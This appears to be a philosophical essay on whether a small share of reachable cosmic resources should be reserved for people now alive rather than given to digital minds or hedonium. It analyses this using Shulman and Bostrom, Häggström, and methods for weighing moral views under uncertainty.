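Baum and Owe accept the arguments against favouring a species merely because it is that species. But they also take seriously the intuition that it is unfair to ask people to cause their own deaths and those of everyone they love, and the idea that existing things are worth preserving. Shulman and Bostrom list four reasons for the split: the risk of moral error, moral pluralism, game theory and realpolitik. The last two apply even if nobody cares about both aims, as long as each aim has supporters who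 can make trouble.

Someone who is certain of total utilitarianism will reject the premise. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if super-beneficiaries already exist, a simple utilitarian should transfer everything to them and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful.

Most people are less certain, but uncertainty alone does not lead to a split. *Stratified Utopia* describes someone with 51 per cent confidence in exotic values and 49 per cent in mundane ones. Exotic values get everything if this person acts on the theory they find most likely, or if they choose the option most likely to be best. The split is a close second under both sets of values, so a rule based only on first choices will never select it. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some other methods would also spend everything on super-beneficiaries, even for someone who thinks this is probably not the best use of resources.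 They find it more plausible that the right method sets something aside for existing humans.

The share is harder to justify once super-beneficiaries exist. Before then, reserving it means some minds never come into being, which on a person-affecting view is bad for nobody. Afterwards, it means withholding resources from conscious beings who could benefit from them more than we do. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether special treatment for humans would then resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. As a partial answer, they point out that people already think it acceptable to protect minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. They think the human share could be defensible as a practical compromise even if it is not optimal under fundamental moral theory.

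The strength of the new minds' claim may depend on how many of them it takes to outweigh a human. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate a single mind that can benefit more than any human with a crowd of minds that can benefit more in total. Someone who denies that small benefits to many individuals can together outweigh a large loss to one could reject the crowd's claim, but would need a different argument against the single mind's claim.

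### Fractions and absolute losses

The split is easiest to defend when nobody knows who will end up in control. Suppose that either humans or super-beneficiaries will get everything, and that each side's victory is worth roughly nothing by the other's standard. On Shulman and Bostrom's figures, a total utilitarian should prefer the split unless super-beneficiaries have more than a 99.99 per cent chance of winning. The split is better by the ordinary human standard unless humans have more than a 90 per cent chance. If neither side's chance exceeds its limit, the split is better by both standards, so nobody has to weigh a gain on one against a loss on the other. This assumes that the split will hold once the parties agree to it.

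A decision-maker who can simply choose to optimise everything faces no such gamble. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, imagines Bostrom in this position, finishing an AI's programming and choosing between a universe of hedonium and the same universe with the Milky Way set aside as a preserve. The two worlds differ only in the Milky Way, so Häggström argues that the rest of the universe is irrelevant to the choice. The preserve might contain 10²⁴ thriving beings, while the same galaxy turned into hedonium might contain 10⁴⁵ even happier beings for about as long. Under the morality that the scenario assumes, choosing the preserve looks many orders of magnitude worse than every other immoral act ever committed on Earth.

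Häggström suggests that pointing to the small fraction may be as misguided as excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. The two fractions are similar in size, since one person in seven billion is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the population and the Milky Way is 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable galaxies.

The absolute loss from Shulman and Bostrom's split is larger still. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, gives Bostrom's estimate that reachable resources could support at least 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives. The 0.01 per cent reserved for humans could support 10⁵⁴ of those lives, or about 10⁴⁴ for each person now alive. A total utilitarian can agree that the split is 99.99 per cent as good as the alternative and still consider it a catastrophe.

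Häggström shares Bostrom's intuitive preference for the preserve and does not conclude that we should optimise everything. He doesn't know which world to choose in such extreme circumstances, and admits that the argument from fractions might be tempting. He objects only to Bostrom's claim that choosing the preserve is consistent with placing great weight on morality.

Bostrom has a better defence on that narrow point than Häggström allows. How much weight people place on morality depends on what they do with everything they control. Someone with $10 billion who gives away all but $1 million has kept 0.01 per cent. The last million could still save lives, but few people would accuse the donor of caring little about morality. In Häggström's version of the choice, the other galaxies become hedonium whatever Bostrom does, as if someone else had already donated them. If they were Bostrom's to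 give, giving them up would show great concern for morality. But this defends only the donor's character, which a total utilitarian can praise while still condemning the decision to keep the last million.

The comparison with murder also leaves out a difference that matters to most people. A murder victim loses a life, while the 10⁴⁵ beings would never exist. Optimising everything would kill eight billion people. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than failing to create therefore has a reason to keep the preserve that doesn't depend on how small a share it takes. That reason isn't available to someone who accepts, as Bostrom's scenario requires, that only the balance of pleasure over suffering determines what is right.

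### Can hedging answer the objection?

The commenter diegocaleiro replied sharply to Häggström's objection in *Superintelligence 24*, arguing that we would still be uncertain about the whole project, that a finite amount of good may not matter in an infinite universe, and that people may be more likely to build the AI correctly if they can keep some of their own galaxy. Another commenter objected that if infinity made finite losses irrelevant, no finite action would ever matter. The arguments about uncertainty and incentives are more promising.

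Optimisation might fail. Baum and Owe mention an AI that misunderstands an instruction to maximise happiness and fills the cosmos with worthless smiley faces. If Earth is outside the optimised region and the failure doesn't spread there, something of value survives.

This hedge is worth surprisingly little to a total utilitarian. On Häggström's numbers, the preserve guarantees 10²⁴ beings, while successful optimisation would produce 10⁴⁵, so the guarantee is worth having only if the chance of success is below about one in 10²¹. The preserve is worth far more if its survivors could notice that optimisation had failed and try again. Setting aside the Milky Way would then be worthwhile if it raised the chance of eventually filling the universe with happiness by more than one in 20 billion.

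Baum and Owe's political argument has the same structure. People who disagree this deeply about the cosmos might go to war. The world has some 13,400 nuclear weapons by Baum and Owe's figure, and a large enough war could end civilisation before it did anything in space. If promising the Milky Way preserve reduces the chance of such a war by even one in 10 billion, a total utilitarian gains more than they lose by setting the preserve aside. For the 99.99 per cent split, the reduction has to be more than one in 10,000. These comparisons are in absolute terms, since a one in 10,000 chance of 10⁵⁸ lives is worth 10⁵⁴ lives. They give a total utilitarian a good reason to offer the share, but no reason to keep the promise if breaking it later would be safe.

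Hedging against moral error is different, because the mistake would be in total utilitarianism itself. If that view is wrong, optimising everything might kill eight billion people for no good reason. If it is right, setting aside a 0.01 per cent share to spare them means 10⁵⁴ fewer lives. We can't weigh these two errors by counting lives, because whether lives simply add up is part of what is in doubt. How the errors compare depends on how we put the two views on one scale.

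Pluralists face a similar problem even if they have no doubts about their view. Someone may think that total welfare matters and that the survival of existing people matters in addition. But if each existing person counts for a thousand merely possible ones, eight billion people count for 8 × 10¹² possible lives, which is still negligible compared with 10⁵⁴. A pluralist who wants to keep the share has to limit how much the total can count, or give existing people a kind of claim that larger numbers can't outweigh.

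### How small can the share become?

None of these arguments requires two million galaxies. The table below shows what smaller shares would use and provide. It scales Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁸ lives by the number of galaxies and stars in each share. The last column shows each share's value to someone who values every tenfold increase in power equally, on a scale from 0 per cent (humanity's present power) to 100 per cent (all reachable starlight).

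| What is set aside | Simulated lives forgone | Lives forgone per person now alive | Value if each tenfold increase counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent of everything | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁴⁴ | 88% |
| The Milky Way | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 6 × 10³⁷ | 73% |
| The Sun | 10³⁶ | 10²⁶ | 40% |
| Sunlight that falls on Earth | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 12% |

The wish for eight billion long and healthy lives is fully satisfied in every row. Cutting the share from 0.01 per cent to Earth's sunlight therefore reduces the loss by a factor of about 2 × 10²⁷ and still leaves that wish fully satisfied. People who would go on enjoying each tenfold increase would be worse off after the cut, so they have a reason to insist on galaxies.

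The cut makes the share much easier to grant, but it doesn't answer the objection about absolute losses. Even in the last row, we give up 60 million billion possible lives for each person we protect. Anyone who thinks those lives count as much as ours should still reject the share.

A share far enough below the sunlight that reaches Earth would no longer fully satisfy the bounded preference. Keeping eight billion bodies running takes 800 billion watts, about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ of the starlight within reach. A share that small would leave no power for homes or hospitals, or to cover the losses involved in growing food. Humanity now controls 12 trillion watts and does not yet give everyone a long and healthy life, although poverty and the limits of medicine are also to blame. The safe minimum probably lies between 12 trillion watts and the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts that reach Earth from the Sun.

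If people could live on as simulations, they would need far fewer resources. Eight billion simulated lives are 8 × 10⁻⁴⁹ of Bostrom's total and would displace only eight billion others. The conflict would then almost disappear, apart from the extra pleasure that hedonium could produce with the same computing power. But many people don't believe they would survive as simulations, so simulating them would not satisfy their preference at all.

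Limiting how long the reserve lasts would also reduce the resources it uses. If the Sun's usefulness is spread evenly over its remaining five billion years, reserving it for 1,000 years uses only two ten-millionths of that usefulness. *Stratified Utopia* opposes such leases because the residents would eventually be told that the lease had ended. Everyone alive today might be dead by then, but their descendants would be alive unless people had stopped having children, and people who want long lives usually want them for their grandchildren too.

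### Leaving the cosmos untouched

The split can also look too generous to the linear aim. *Stratified Utopia* includes the complaint that it is troubling to give one set of values 99 per cent of the stars and call that fair. Its author replies that the worth of a share depends on what people want from it, not on how many stars it contains. This reply is persuasive when the people with the small share have no use for more.

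Some people do object to what happens in the other 99 per cent. Baum and Owe discuss the view that a civilisation should leave the whole cosmos roughly as it is. Some environmental philosophers value natural processes even where there is no life, because those processes created everything that exists, including us. Some also think it is geocentric to impose ideas of value from Earth on other worlds. Baum and Owe are sceptical because Earth, being full of life, seems much more valuable than any other known planet, and turning it into another dead planet would be almost unthinkable. They conclude that turning dead planets into Earths would clearly be good.

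This is unlikely to persuade someone who values a dead planet because nobody has interfered with it. A person can think it terrible to burn down a library without thinking that we should pulp every forest to fill more libraries. Still, anyone who values happy lives at all would have to value bare rock very strongly to leave 10²² stars unused for its sake.

A small preserve can't satisfy this objection, because the wish to leave the cosmos alone is linear. Every star that a civilisation rebuilds is a further loss, so a reserve of 0.01 per cent gives the objector 0.01 per cent of what they want. To get half of it, they would have to take half the universe from everyone else. *Greening the Universe* (Owe, 2022) takes a position between leaving space alone and filling it with happy minds. It proposes starting from ecocentrism, which values whole ecosystems as well as the individuals in them.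 But a small share can't satisfy someone who wants as many flourishing ecosystems as possible either, since each additional planet could support more of them.

A narrower wish to protect special places would require far fewer resources. Baum and Owe suggest extra preserves wherever there is alien life or something else of particular significance, an arrangement they call "Indigenous Cosmic Cheese" because of the holes. If one star in a million had such a place nearby, sparing all of those stars would take a millionth of the total resources away from a linear aim, a hundredth of what Shulman and Bostrom would set aside for humans.

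## How the two aims are put on one scale

Setting aside a small share of resources takes very little from a linear aim, but whether it is worth doing depends on how that loss compares with what the share achieves for the other aim. Comparing them requires an exchange rate between the two aims, and different ways of choosing one lead to opposite conclusions about the same star.

### A threshold for the weight

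Let *x* be the fraction of reachable resources that goes to the bounded preference, and *c* the fraction that fully satisfies it. The preference is then satisfied to degree min(*x*/*c*, 1), and the linear aim gets 1 − *x*. Both scales run from 0 to 1. If the bounded preference has weight *w* and the linear aim has the remaining weight 1 − *w*, the total value is

*V*(*x*) = *w* · min(*x*/*c*, 1) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*)

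Until *x* reaches *c*, each further unit of resources adds *w*/*c* to the first term and takes 1 − *w* from the second. The transfer is worth making if *w*/*c* ≥ 1 − *w*, which rearranges to

*w* ≥ *c*/(1 + *c*)

Transfers beyond *c* only lose value, so the best choice is *x* = *c* if the weight is above the threshold and *x* = 0 if it is below.

For a reserve the size of the Milky Way, *c* is 5 × 10⁻¹¹, so a weight of one in twenty billion is enough. The threshold is 10⁻²² for the Sun and 4.5 × 10⁻³² for the sunlight that falls on Earth. Someone whose weight is 10⁻³⁰ would not leave the Sun to the present population but would let them keep Earth's sunlight.

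If the weight is zero, *V*(*x*) is just 1 − *x*, which is highest at *x* = 0 whatever *c* is. Lowering *c* lowers the threshold but never brings it to zero. Lowering *c* can therefore change the choice of someone who cares a little about the present population, but not of someone who doesn't care at all.

With the smooth function *x*/(*x* + *c*), the threshold for giving anything is the same, but above it the best share grows gradually, as √(*cw*/(1 − *w*)) − *c*. If *c* is 5 × 10⁻¹¹, someone at twice the threshold would give 0.41*c*, which satisfies 29 per cent of the preference. Someone who weighted the two aims equally would give about 140,000 galaxies, and each aim would fall short of its maximum by only seven parts in a million.

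These thresholds, which look very easy to meet, depend on both scales running from 0 to 1. Before any weights are applied, that choice treats long lives for eight billion people as an improvement of the same size as filling the universe with happiness. MacAskill warns against this step in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), an online forum summary of *No Easy Eutopia*. He writes that making moral views agree on the difference between 0 and 100 per cent "would be a big mistake" and that it seems natural only because of the notation.

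### If every life counts the same

A more demanding exchange rate values a good life equally wherever it is lived and whoever lives it. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that one star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds at once. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars, so on his figures this exchange rate would count about 10³⁸ possible lives every century.

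A single star could support 10²⁵ lives, which is 1.25 × 10¹⁵ times the present population. Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so if computing power is proportional to energy, Earth's sunlight could support 4.5 × 10¹⁵ lives, or about 560,000 times the present population.

On this unit, a reserve saves eight billion lives and displaces however many others its resources could have supported. It is worth having only if each living person counts for at least as many possible people as the reserve displaces per person:

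| What is set aside | Weight needed if both scales run from 0 to 1 | Possible lives each living person must outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| The Milky Way | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| The Sun | 10⁻²² | 1.25 × 10¹⁵ |
| Sunlight that falls on Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻³² | 560,000 |

The last column covers a single century. Over the whole future, the middle figure is about 10²⁶, as in the previous section.

At 10²⁵ lives per star, 10²² stars could support 10⁴⁷ lives, and eight billion is 8 × 10⁻³⁸ of that total. Counting every life equally therefore gives the bounded preference a weight of 8 × 10⁻³⁸. The threshold for one star is 1.25 × 10¹⁵ times as large.

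Shrinking the reserve doesn't close the gap, because even someone who used only the energy their body burns would displace more than one other person. By Bostrom's figures, each watt of a Sun-like star's output could power about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the 100 watts that keep one human body alive could run 2.6 simulated minds.

Nearly all of this depends on simulated minds having lives as good as ours. If we use Bostrom's more cautious figure of ten billion biological humans per star, each living person would need to outweigh only 1.25 others to justify keeping the Sun. But even if there is only a one in a million chance that simulated lives count fully, the expected number that one star could support is still 10¹⁹, and each living person would have to outweigh more than a billion of them.

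Someone who is unsure which moral view is right can use the same unit. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, compare total utilitarianism with a utilitarian view on which only people alive now count. They find it intuitively obvious that the two views share a unit, because the views agree about choices that affect only people alive now. If someone's credence (degree of belief between 0 and 1) that only the living count is *q*, and their credence in total utilitarianism is 1 − *q*, the reserve has positive expected value when 8 × 10⁹ > (1 − *q*)*n*. This is because the eight billion lives a reserve would save count on both views, while the *n* lives it would displace count only on total utilitarianism. For Earth's sunlight, *q* would have to be above 99.9998 per cent. For the Sun, 1 − *q* would have to be below one part in 10¹⁵.

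Philosophers call this problem "swamping". Brian Hedden's example, which MacAskill and colleagues quote, is a policy that raises the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halves average happiness. If one unit of average welfare counts the same as one unit of total welfare, anyone less than 99.9999999916 per cent sure of average utilitarianism should support the policy. Hedden thinks this is crazy. One response is to look for an exchange rate that doesn't make one view decisive even when we have little confidence in it.

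### Range, variance and pairwise comparison

Neither aim fixes how its units convert into the other's. If we multiply every value on someone's scale by ten, or add seven to each, the scale still ranks every gamble in the same order. The unit is therefore arbitrary, and "normalisation" means choosing units for several views so that we can add their values.

Range normalisation makes the gap between the best and the worst outcome the same size on every view. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a version of it as a principle of fair competition between moral theories. With this method and the simple scales above, *w* equals a person's credence that the bounded preference is what matters.

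In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue that range normalisation is unfair. They imagine Sophie, who has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism that stops counting at ten billion lives and 1 per cent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes this lie as bad under the second theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under the first. Sophie would therefore have to tell the truth even if her credence in the second theory were only 0.000001 per cent.

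The rule against lying has this power because it sorts almost all options into two groups, acceptable and forbidden, at opposite ends of its range. The wish for eight billion long lives is similar, because in most futures that a powerful civilisation might choose, the present population either gets long lives or is dead. Sophie's case is therefore a warning about the one in twenty billion threshold, which gets its force in the same way.

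Variance normalisation uses all of a view's values instead of only the highest and lowest. A view's variance is the average squared distance between each option's value and the mean value of all options, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Dividing each view's values by their standard deviation gives every view the same variance.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend this as the best way to give theories with equal credence "equal say". In one of their arguments, which is geometric, each theory is a point whose coordinates are the values it gives to two options. Theories that are indifferent between the options lie on a diagonal line and never affect a decision. They measure a theory's influence by its distance from that line, which is proportional to the standard deviation of the values it gives. This result depends on using straight-line distance. If we instead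 measured distance by the largest single difference between coordinates, the same argument would support range normalisation.

Their other argument concerns how much a small increase in credence in a theory would improve decisions by that theory's own standard. They prove that only variance normalisation makes this improvement equal for all theories.

For the reserved share, variance normalisation gives an answer much closer to range normalisation than to the equal counting of lives. Suppose that, before any evidence, the present population is as likely as not to get long lives. The bounded preference then has a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that the linear aim has a one in a million chance of complete success and otherwise achieves nothing, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.001. Dividing each aim's values by its standard deviation gives the bounded preference a range of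 2 and the linear aim a range of 1,000. The threshold for setting aside the Milky Way is then 500 times higher than under range normalisation, but still only one in 40 million. It would reach 50 per cent only if the linear aim's chance of success were about 6 × 10⁻²².

Pairwise comparison uses something that two views agree about as their shared unit, as with total utilitarianism and the view that only the living count. MacAskill and colleagues argue that no purely statistical method can respect such agreement. They compare a utilitarian who counts only humans with one who also counts animals, each at half the value of a human. A world of 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 to the first and 500 to the second, and both value the humans at 100. Range normalisation shrinks the second scale until its maximum is also 100, so the humans are worth only 20 on it.

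The distortion is far worse at cosmic scale. If we normalise by range, saving a living person gets 8 × 10⁻³⁸ times as much weight under total utilitarianism as under the view that only the living matter, although both views count that person as one life.

But pairwise comparison doesn't require counting lives equally. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who at first cares more about family and friends than about strangers, then comes to think that everyone's welfare matters equally. She could decide either that family ties add nothing to the value of a life or that everyone is family. Both conclusions rank all outcomes the same way, but the second gives every life more value. Similarly, someone could think that our relationship to people now alive gives their lives extra weight. On Bostrom's figures, though, that relationship would have to multiply the value of a life by 10¹⁵ to justify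 keeping the Sun, and it is hard to think of any human tie that strong. Most people who want to protect the living probably have something like lexical priority in mind, rather than a very large multiplier.

### How each method ranks two gambles

Forethought shows how much the choice of method matters with an example of three utilitarian views, each held with a credence of one third:

| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
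|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

If we accept these numbers, the common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy people has an average value of (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53. Someone with these credences should find it as good as a gamble with a 53 per cent chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. On the pure linear view alone, a chance of one in 10,000 would make the gamble equally good. But the figure of 0.53 depends on setting extinction to 0 and the best feasible future to 1 on every view, a choice MacAskill and Moorhouse call entirely arbitrary.

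They then compare two options:

| Option | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Setting extinction to 0 and the best future to 1 strongly favours safety and makes the upside-focused option far worse than extinction. Variance normalisation makes the two options about equally attractive, with safety slightly ahead. Pairwise comparison makes the upside-focused option much better than safety.

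We can reproduce these verdicts from the first table by treating eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst. In the results below, extinction is always 0, and only the numbers within a row are comparable:

| What the views agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between extinction and best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Gap between worst and best (range) | 0.14 | 0.17 |
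| Gap between worst and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Variance, if dystopia has a 1% prior chance | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Variance, if all four futures are equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Pairwise comparison | 167 | 1,667 |

The −333 comes almost entirely from one cell of the first table. A 10 per cent chance of dystopia subtracts 1,000 units on the view with no lower bound, and one third of that is 333. Range normalisation avoids this by compressing that view's scale, which runs from −10,000 to 1, to the same length as the others.

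Forethought's pairwise comparison works in two steps. First, the unbounded view and the view bounded only above both treat bads as adding up without limit, so they should give the worst future the same value, which requires multiplying the unbounded column by 10,000. Second, the two bounded views agree about all futures better than extinction, so their columns stay as they are. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on the others, so the unbounded view decides the result. The same multiplication puts the common-sense utopia at 1 on the unbounded view, close to its 0.8 on the other two, so the three views disagree mainly about how much better a vast future could be.

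The two variance rows differ only in the prior probability of each future (in the first, the other three futures share the remaining 99 per cent equally). Making dystopia less likely reverses the ranking, because a rarer disaster adds less to the variance of the view on which it is worst, so each unit on that view then gets more weight. Whether variance normalisation favours safety therefore depends on the prior probabilities, which are very hard to justify for the far future.

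MacAskill and Moorhouse tentatively suggest that the gap between extinction and the best future should count for more on the unbounded view than on either bounded one. Pairwise comparison clearly supports this, but variance normalisation supports it only for some priors. With a 1 per cent chance of dystopia, for example, variance normalisation makes the gap smaller on the unbounded view (2.05 standard deviations) than on the view bounded above and below (2.18).

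### Options that nobody will choose

A statistical method also needs a set of options from which to calculate the range or variance. Narrow methods use only the options available in the present decision, while broad methods use every option a person might ever face.

Suppose the only question is whether to set aside the Milky Way for the present population. If it is set aside, the bounded preference gains all of its possible value, and the linear aim loses 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of its possible value. A narrow range method scales both differences to the same size. The present population then gets the Milky Way only if the credence in their claim is above 50 per cent, however small the linear aim's loss is.

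Adding the option of giving the present population the entire universe extends the range of the linear aim, which lowers the threshold from one half to one in twenty billion. Nobody would choose this option, because it leaves nothing for the linear aim and gains nothing over the smaller reserve.

This seems a serious defect for anyone who wants to know whether cheapness matters. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that narrow methods can give a different result when an unchosen option is removed. They tentatively accept this because people can use narrow methods, whereas nobody knows where a given option ranks among all possible ones. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer broad methods, partly because narrow ones can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A in three separate decisions. MacAskill and Ord helped write both works.

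Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation can also recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory being considered. A simple example shows this for the narrow version. Suppose someone divides their credence equally among three views and faces three yes-or-no decisions. In each decision, saying yes is one unit better than saying no on two of the views and ten units worse on the third, which is a different view each time. Narrow normalisation makes all these differences the same size, so it recommends yes every time. On each view, the result is two gains of 1 and a loss of 10, which is 8 units worse than saying no every time.

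### When astronomers find more galaxies

Forethought's main objection to range normalisation is about cosmology. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. The best feasible future became correspondingly better on an unbounded view. Someone who normalised by range would then have had to give that view less than a billionth of its former weight, even in choices whose effects she already knew. It seems absurd for a moral view to become irrelevant because the universe turns out to be large.

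The weight needed to justify reserving a star for the present population depends, oddly, on how many stars there are in total. Suppose an astronomer in 1910 believed that the Milky Way, with its 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars, was the whole universe. Setting aside one star for the present population would then require a weight of at least 4 × 10⁻¹². Once she accepts that there are 10²² reachable stars, the threshold falls to 10⁻²². If her weight is 10⁻¹⁵, she should refuse to set the star aside before the discovery and agree to afterwards, though she has learned nothing about ethics, the present population or what that star could support.

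A defender of range normalisation could reply that one star is now a smaller part of what is at stake, which has some appeal when the question is how to divide the whole universe. The reply is much less convincing when the choice is between long lives for everyone now alive and a policy that would let a trillion more people live on Earth in later centuries. Neither option affects another galaxy, but range normalisation makes the trillion lives count for a billion times less after the discovery.

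Another defence is that normalisation is meant to be fair, not to describe how important things are. The linear aim can now affect billions more galaxies, so perhaps it should have less influence over how each star is used. This is reasonable when several people want different things, although they could also bargain instead of adding up their values. It is less convincing for one person who is unsure what is right because, as the philosopher Andrew Sepielli argues, a theory can't be treated unfairly the way a person can.

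The best statistical reply is to fix the scale before considering any astronomy. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose calculating the variance from a person's "fundamental prior", the probabilities they would assign before learning anything about the world. Later discoveries then don't change the scale. Suppose our astronomer's prior gave a one in a million chance to 10²² stars and the remaining probability to 2.5 × 10¹¹. If value is proportional to the number of stars, its standard deviation is about 10¹⁹ stars, and that remains her unit whatever she observes. Filling the small universe is worth 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ units, and filling the large one is worth 1,000. Discovering the large universe rightly raises the stakes for the linear aim without changing the value of each star.

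This answers the objection, but it makes the exchange rate depend on a guess about the prior chance of a large universe. If that chance had been one in a hundred, the unit would be about 10²¹ stars, and each star would count for only a hundredth as much. The unit may not even exist, because, as MacAskill and colleagues point out, an unbounded theory has a finite variance only if the probability of extreme values falls quickly enough. If the probability of there being more than *N* stars falls no faster than 1/*N*², the variance is infinite, and dividing by it would leave the linear aim with no weight. Range normalisation applied to the prior fails more easily, because it needs only a prior that sets no upper limit on the size of the universe to fail.

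One can also skip the statistics and ask directly how many stars' worth of happy lives would be as valuable as long lives for everyone now alive. If the answer is *k*, someone with credence *q* in the bounded preference and 1 − *q* in the linear aim should set aside *n* stars when *qk* ≥ (1 − *q*)*n*. The total number of stars doesn't appear in this formula, so discovering more galaxies makes no difference unless it changes *k*.

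Range normalisation sets *k* at 10²², the number of reachable stars, while counting every life equally sets it at 8 × 10⁻¹⁶. These values are 37 orders of magnitude apart, and most people's considered judgement probably lies between them. Once someone has settled on a value of *k*, only the absolute size of a reserve matters, not the fraction of the universe it takes up, much as Häggström argued about the Milky Way. For example, a person with equal credence in the two aims and a *k* of 1 should gladly leave the present population Earth's sunlight, be indifferent about giving them the whole Sun, and refuse them a second star.

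## Whether the preference should come first

Many people who want to protect everyone now alive would refuse to say how many stars that protection is worth. They would say that eight billion long and healthy lives come first, and that whatever resources are left can go toward happiness elsewhere.

"First" might mean only that people secure the long lives before setting out for the galaxies. Someone could favour that order while thinking both aims equally important, because nearly everyone now alive will be dead in a century, while cosmic expansion puts only about three galaxies a year out of reach. "First" might instead mean extra weight, so that one living person counts for, say, a thousand possible people. At its strongest, it means lexical priority, under which no amount of happiness elsewhere makes up for failing to meet the preference.

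If each living person counted a thousand times as much as a simulated mind, the simulated minds that even one star could support would still easily outweigh the living. Under lexical priority, no number of simulated minds could outweigh the living. A rule about which work to do first doesn't weigh the two groups against each other, but it can turn into lexical priority by accident. If complete safety is impossible, a rule that nobody may leave for the galaxies until the eight billion living people are completely safe would prevent anyone from ever leaving.

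### Urgency and need

Wanting something badly does not by itself give a person a strong claim to it. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) argued that "subjective" standards, which compare people's claims using only their preferences, misjudge how urgent those claims are. His example is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Other people have a stronger reason to help him eat than to help him build, no matter how much he prefers the monument.

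A long and healthy life is about as urgent as anything a person can ask for. Someone who wants to fill a billion galaxies with happiness seems more like the monument builder, even if they would die for that goal. But total utilitarians want the galaxies for the sake of the people who would live there, and a healthy life would be as urgent for those people as it is for us. Urgency is therefore a good reason to put the preference ahead of monuments, but it is no reason to put living people ahead of possible ones unless possible people have no claims at all.

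Scanlon also doubted that our reasons for using an objective standard are conclusive, and suspected they may be circular. If food seems more urgent than a monument only because we already feel obliged to provide food, its urgency can't explain the obligation.

An appeal to needs might explain why the preference should come first. The philosopher David Braybrooke argued in *Meeting Needs* (1987) that social policy should meet "course-of-life" needs, which everyone has, before "adventitious" needs, which arise from a person's particular projects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he counts something as a basic need if a person without it could not be a citizen, parent, householder and worker. His list includes food, rest, education and companionship, and a healthy life clearly belongs with them. A starship is an adventitious need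 of people who want to settle other galaxies. Under Braybrooke's ordering, such projects come next once everyone has the basics, so nearly all the stars are available for a linear aim.

The need to stay alive never ends, a difficulty that MacIntosh, in *The Mutual Limitation of Needs as Bases of Moral Entitlements*, calls "Braybrooke's problem". Medicine can prolong life at ever greater cost, and dialysis can already run to hundreds of thousands of dollars per patient each year. If the need to stay alive outranks every need that isn't a matter of life and death, we must all live in drudgery to pay for one another's extra years. Cheaper technology or the work that longer-lived people do might prevent this, but MacIntosh thinks we can't count on either. A spacefaring civilisation could easily provide eighty healthy years for everyone, but keeping everyone alive indefinitely would take resources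 without end.

MacIntosh eventually suggests that the need to stay alive is the same kind of need as those that projects create, and that people's legitimate needs limit one another. A community should approve only projects that the world's resources can support together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related answer to the complaint that needs are a "bottomless pit". It says that how much a need counts depends on the resources available and the burden on others, among other things. Both answers limit the resources needed to satisfy the preference by giving up its strict precedence.

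Needs don't always come first, even when a group is choosing only for itself. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher James Griffin's example of scholars who would rather extend their library than buy exercise equipment for their health. Insisting that they buy the equipment would be odd. Some people might also choose seventy years and a voyage to another star over ninety years at home, and presumably they should be free to use a reserve meant for healthy lives for the voyage.

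### Having enough

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, and that once everyone does, it doesn't matter if some have more. If eighty healthy years are enough, the preference fits this view well. But as Knight explains in *Enough Is Too Much*, Frankfurt's doctrine focuses on how many people have enough, and critics object that it neglects those who have far less. One more year for someone who would otherwise die at 79 would take priority over 49 more years for someone who would otherwise die at 30, because only the first person would reach eighty.

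Most later defenders also care about bringing people closer to the line. In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Crisp arrives at such a view by testing a rival view, on which benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. In his illustration, raising someone from level 1 to level 2 scores 100, the next step scores 99, and so on down to 1 for the step from level 100 to 101. We can either raise ten people from level 1 to level 51 or give 15,000 people at level 98 a very good chocolate that takes them to 99. Helping the ten scores 37,750 and the chocolates score 45,000, so the rival view favors the chocolates, which Crisp finds unacceptable.

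Pursuing a linear aim could supply chocolates in astronomical numbers. On Crisp's scale, raising all eight billion people from the bottom to the top scores about 4 × 10¹³, and 1.4 × 10¹³ chocolates would score higher. On Bostrom's figures, a trillionth of one star's output could run nearly enough minds to eat them.

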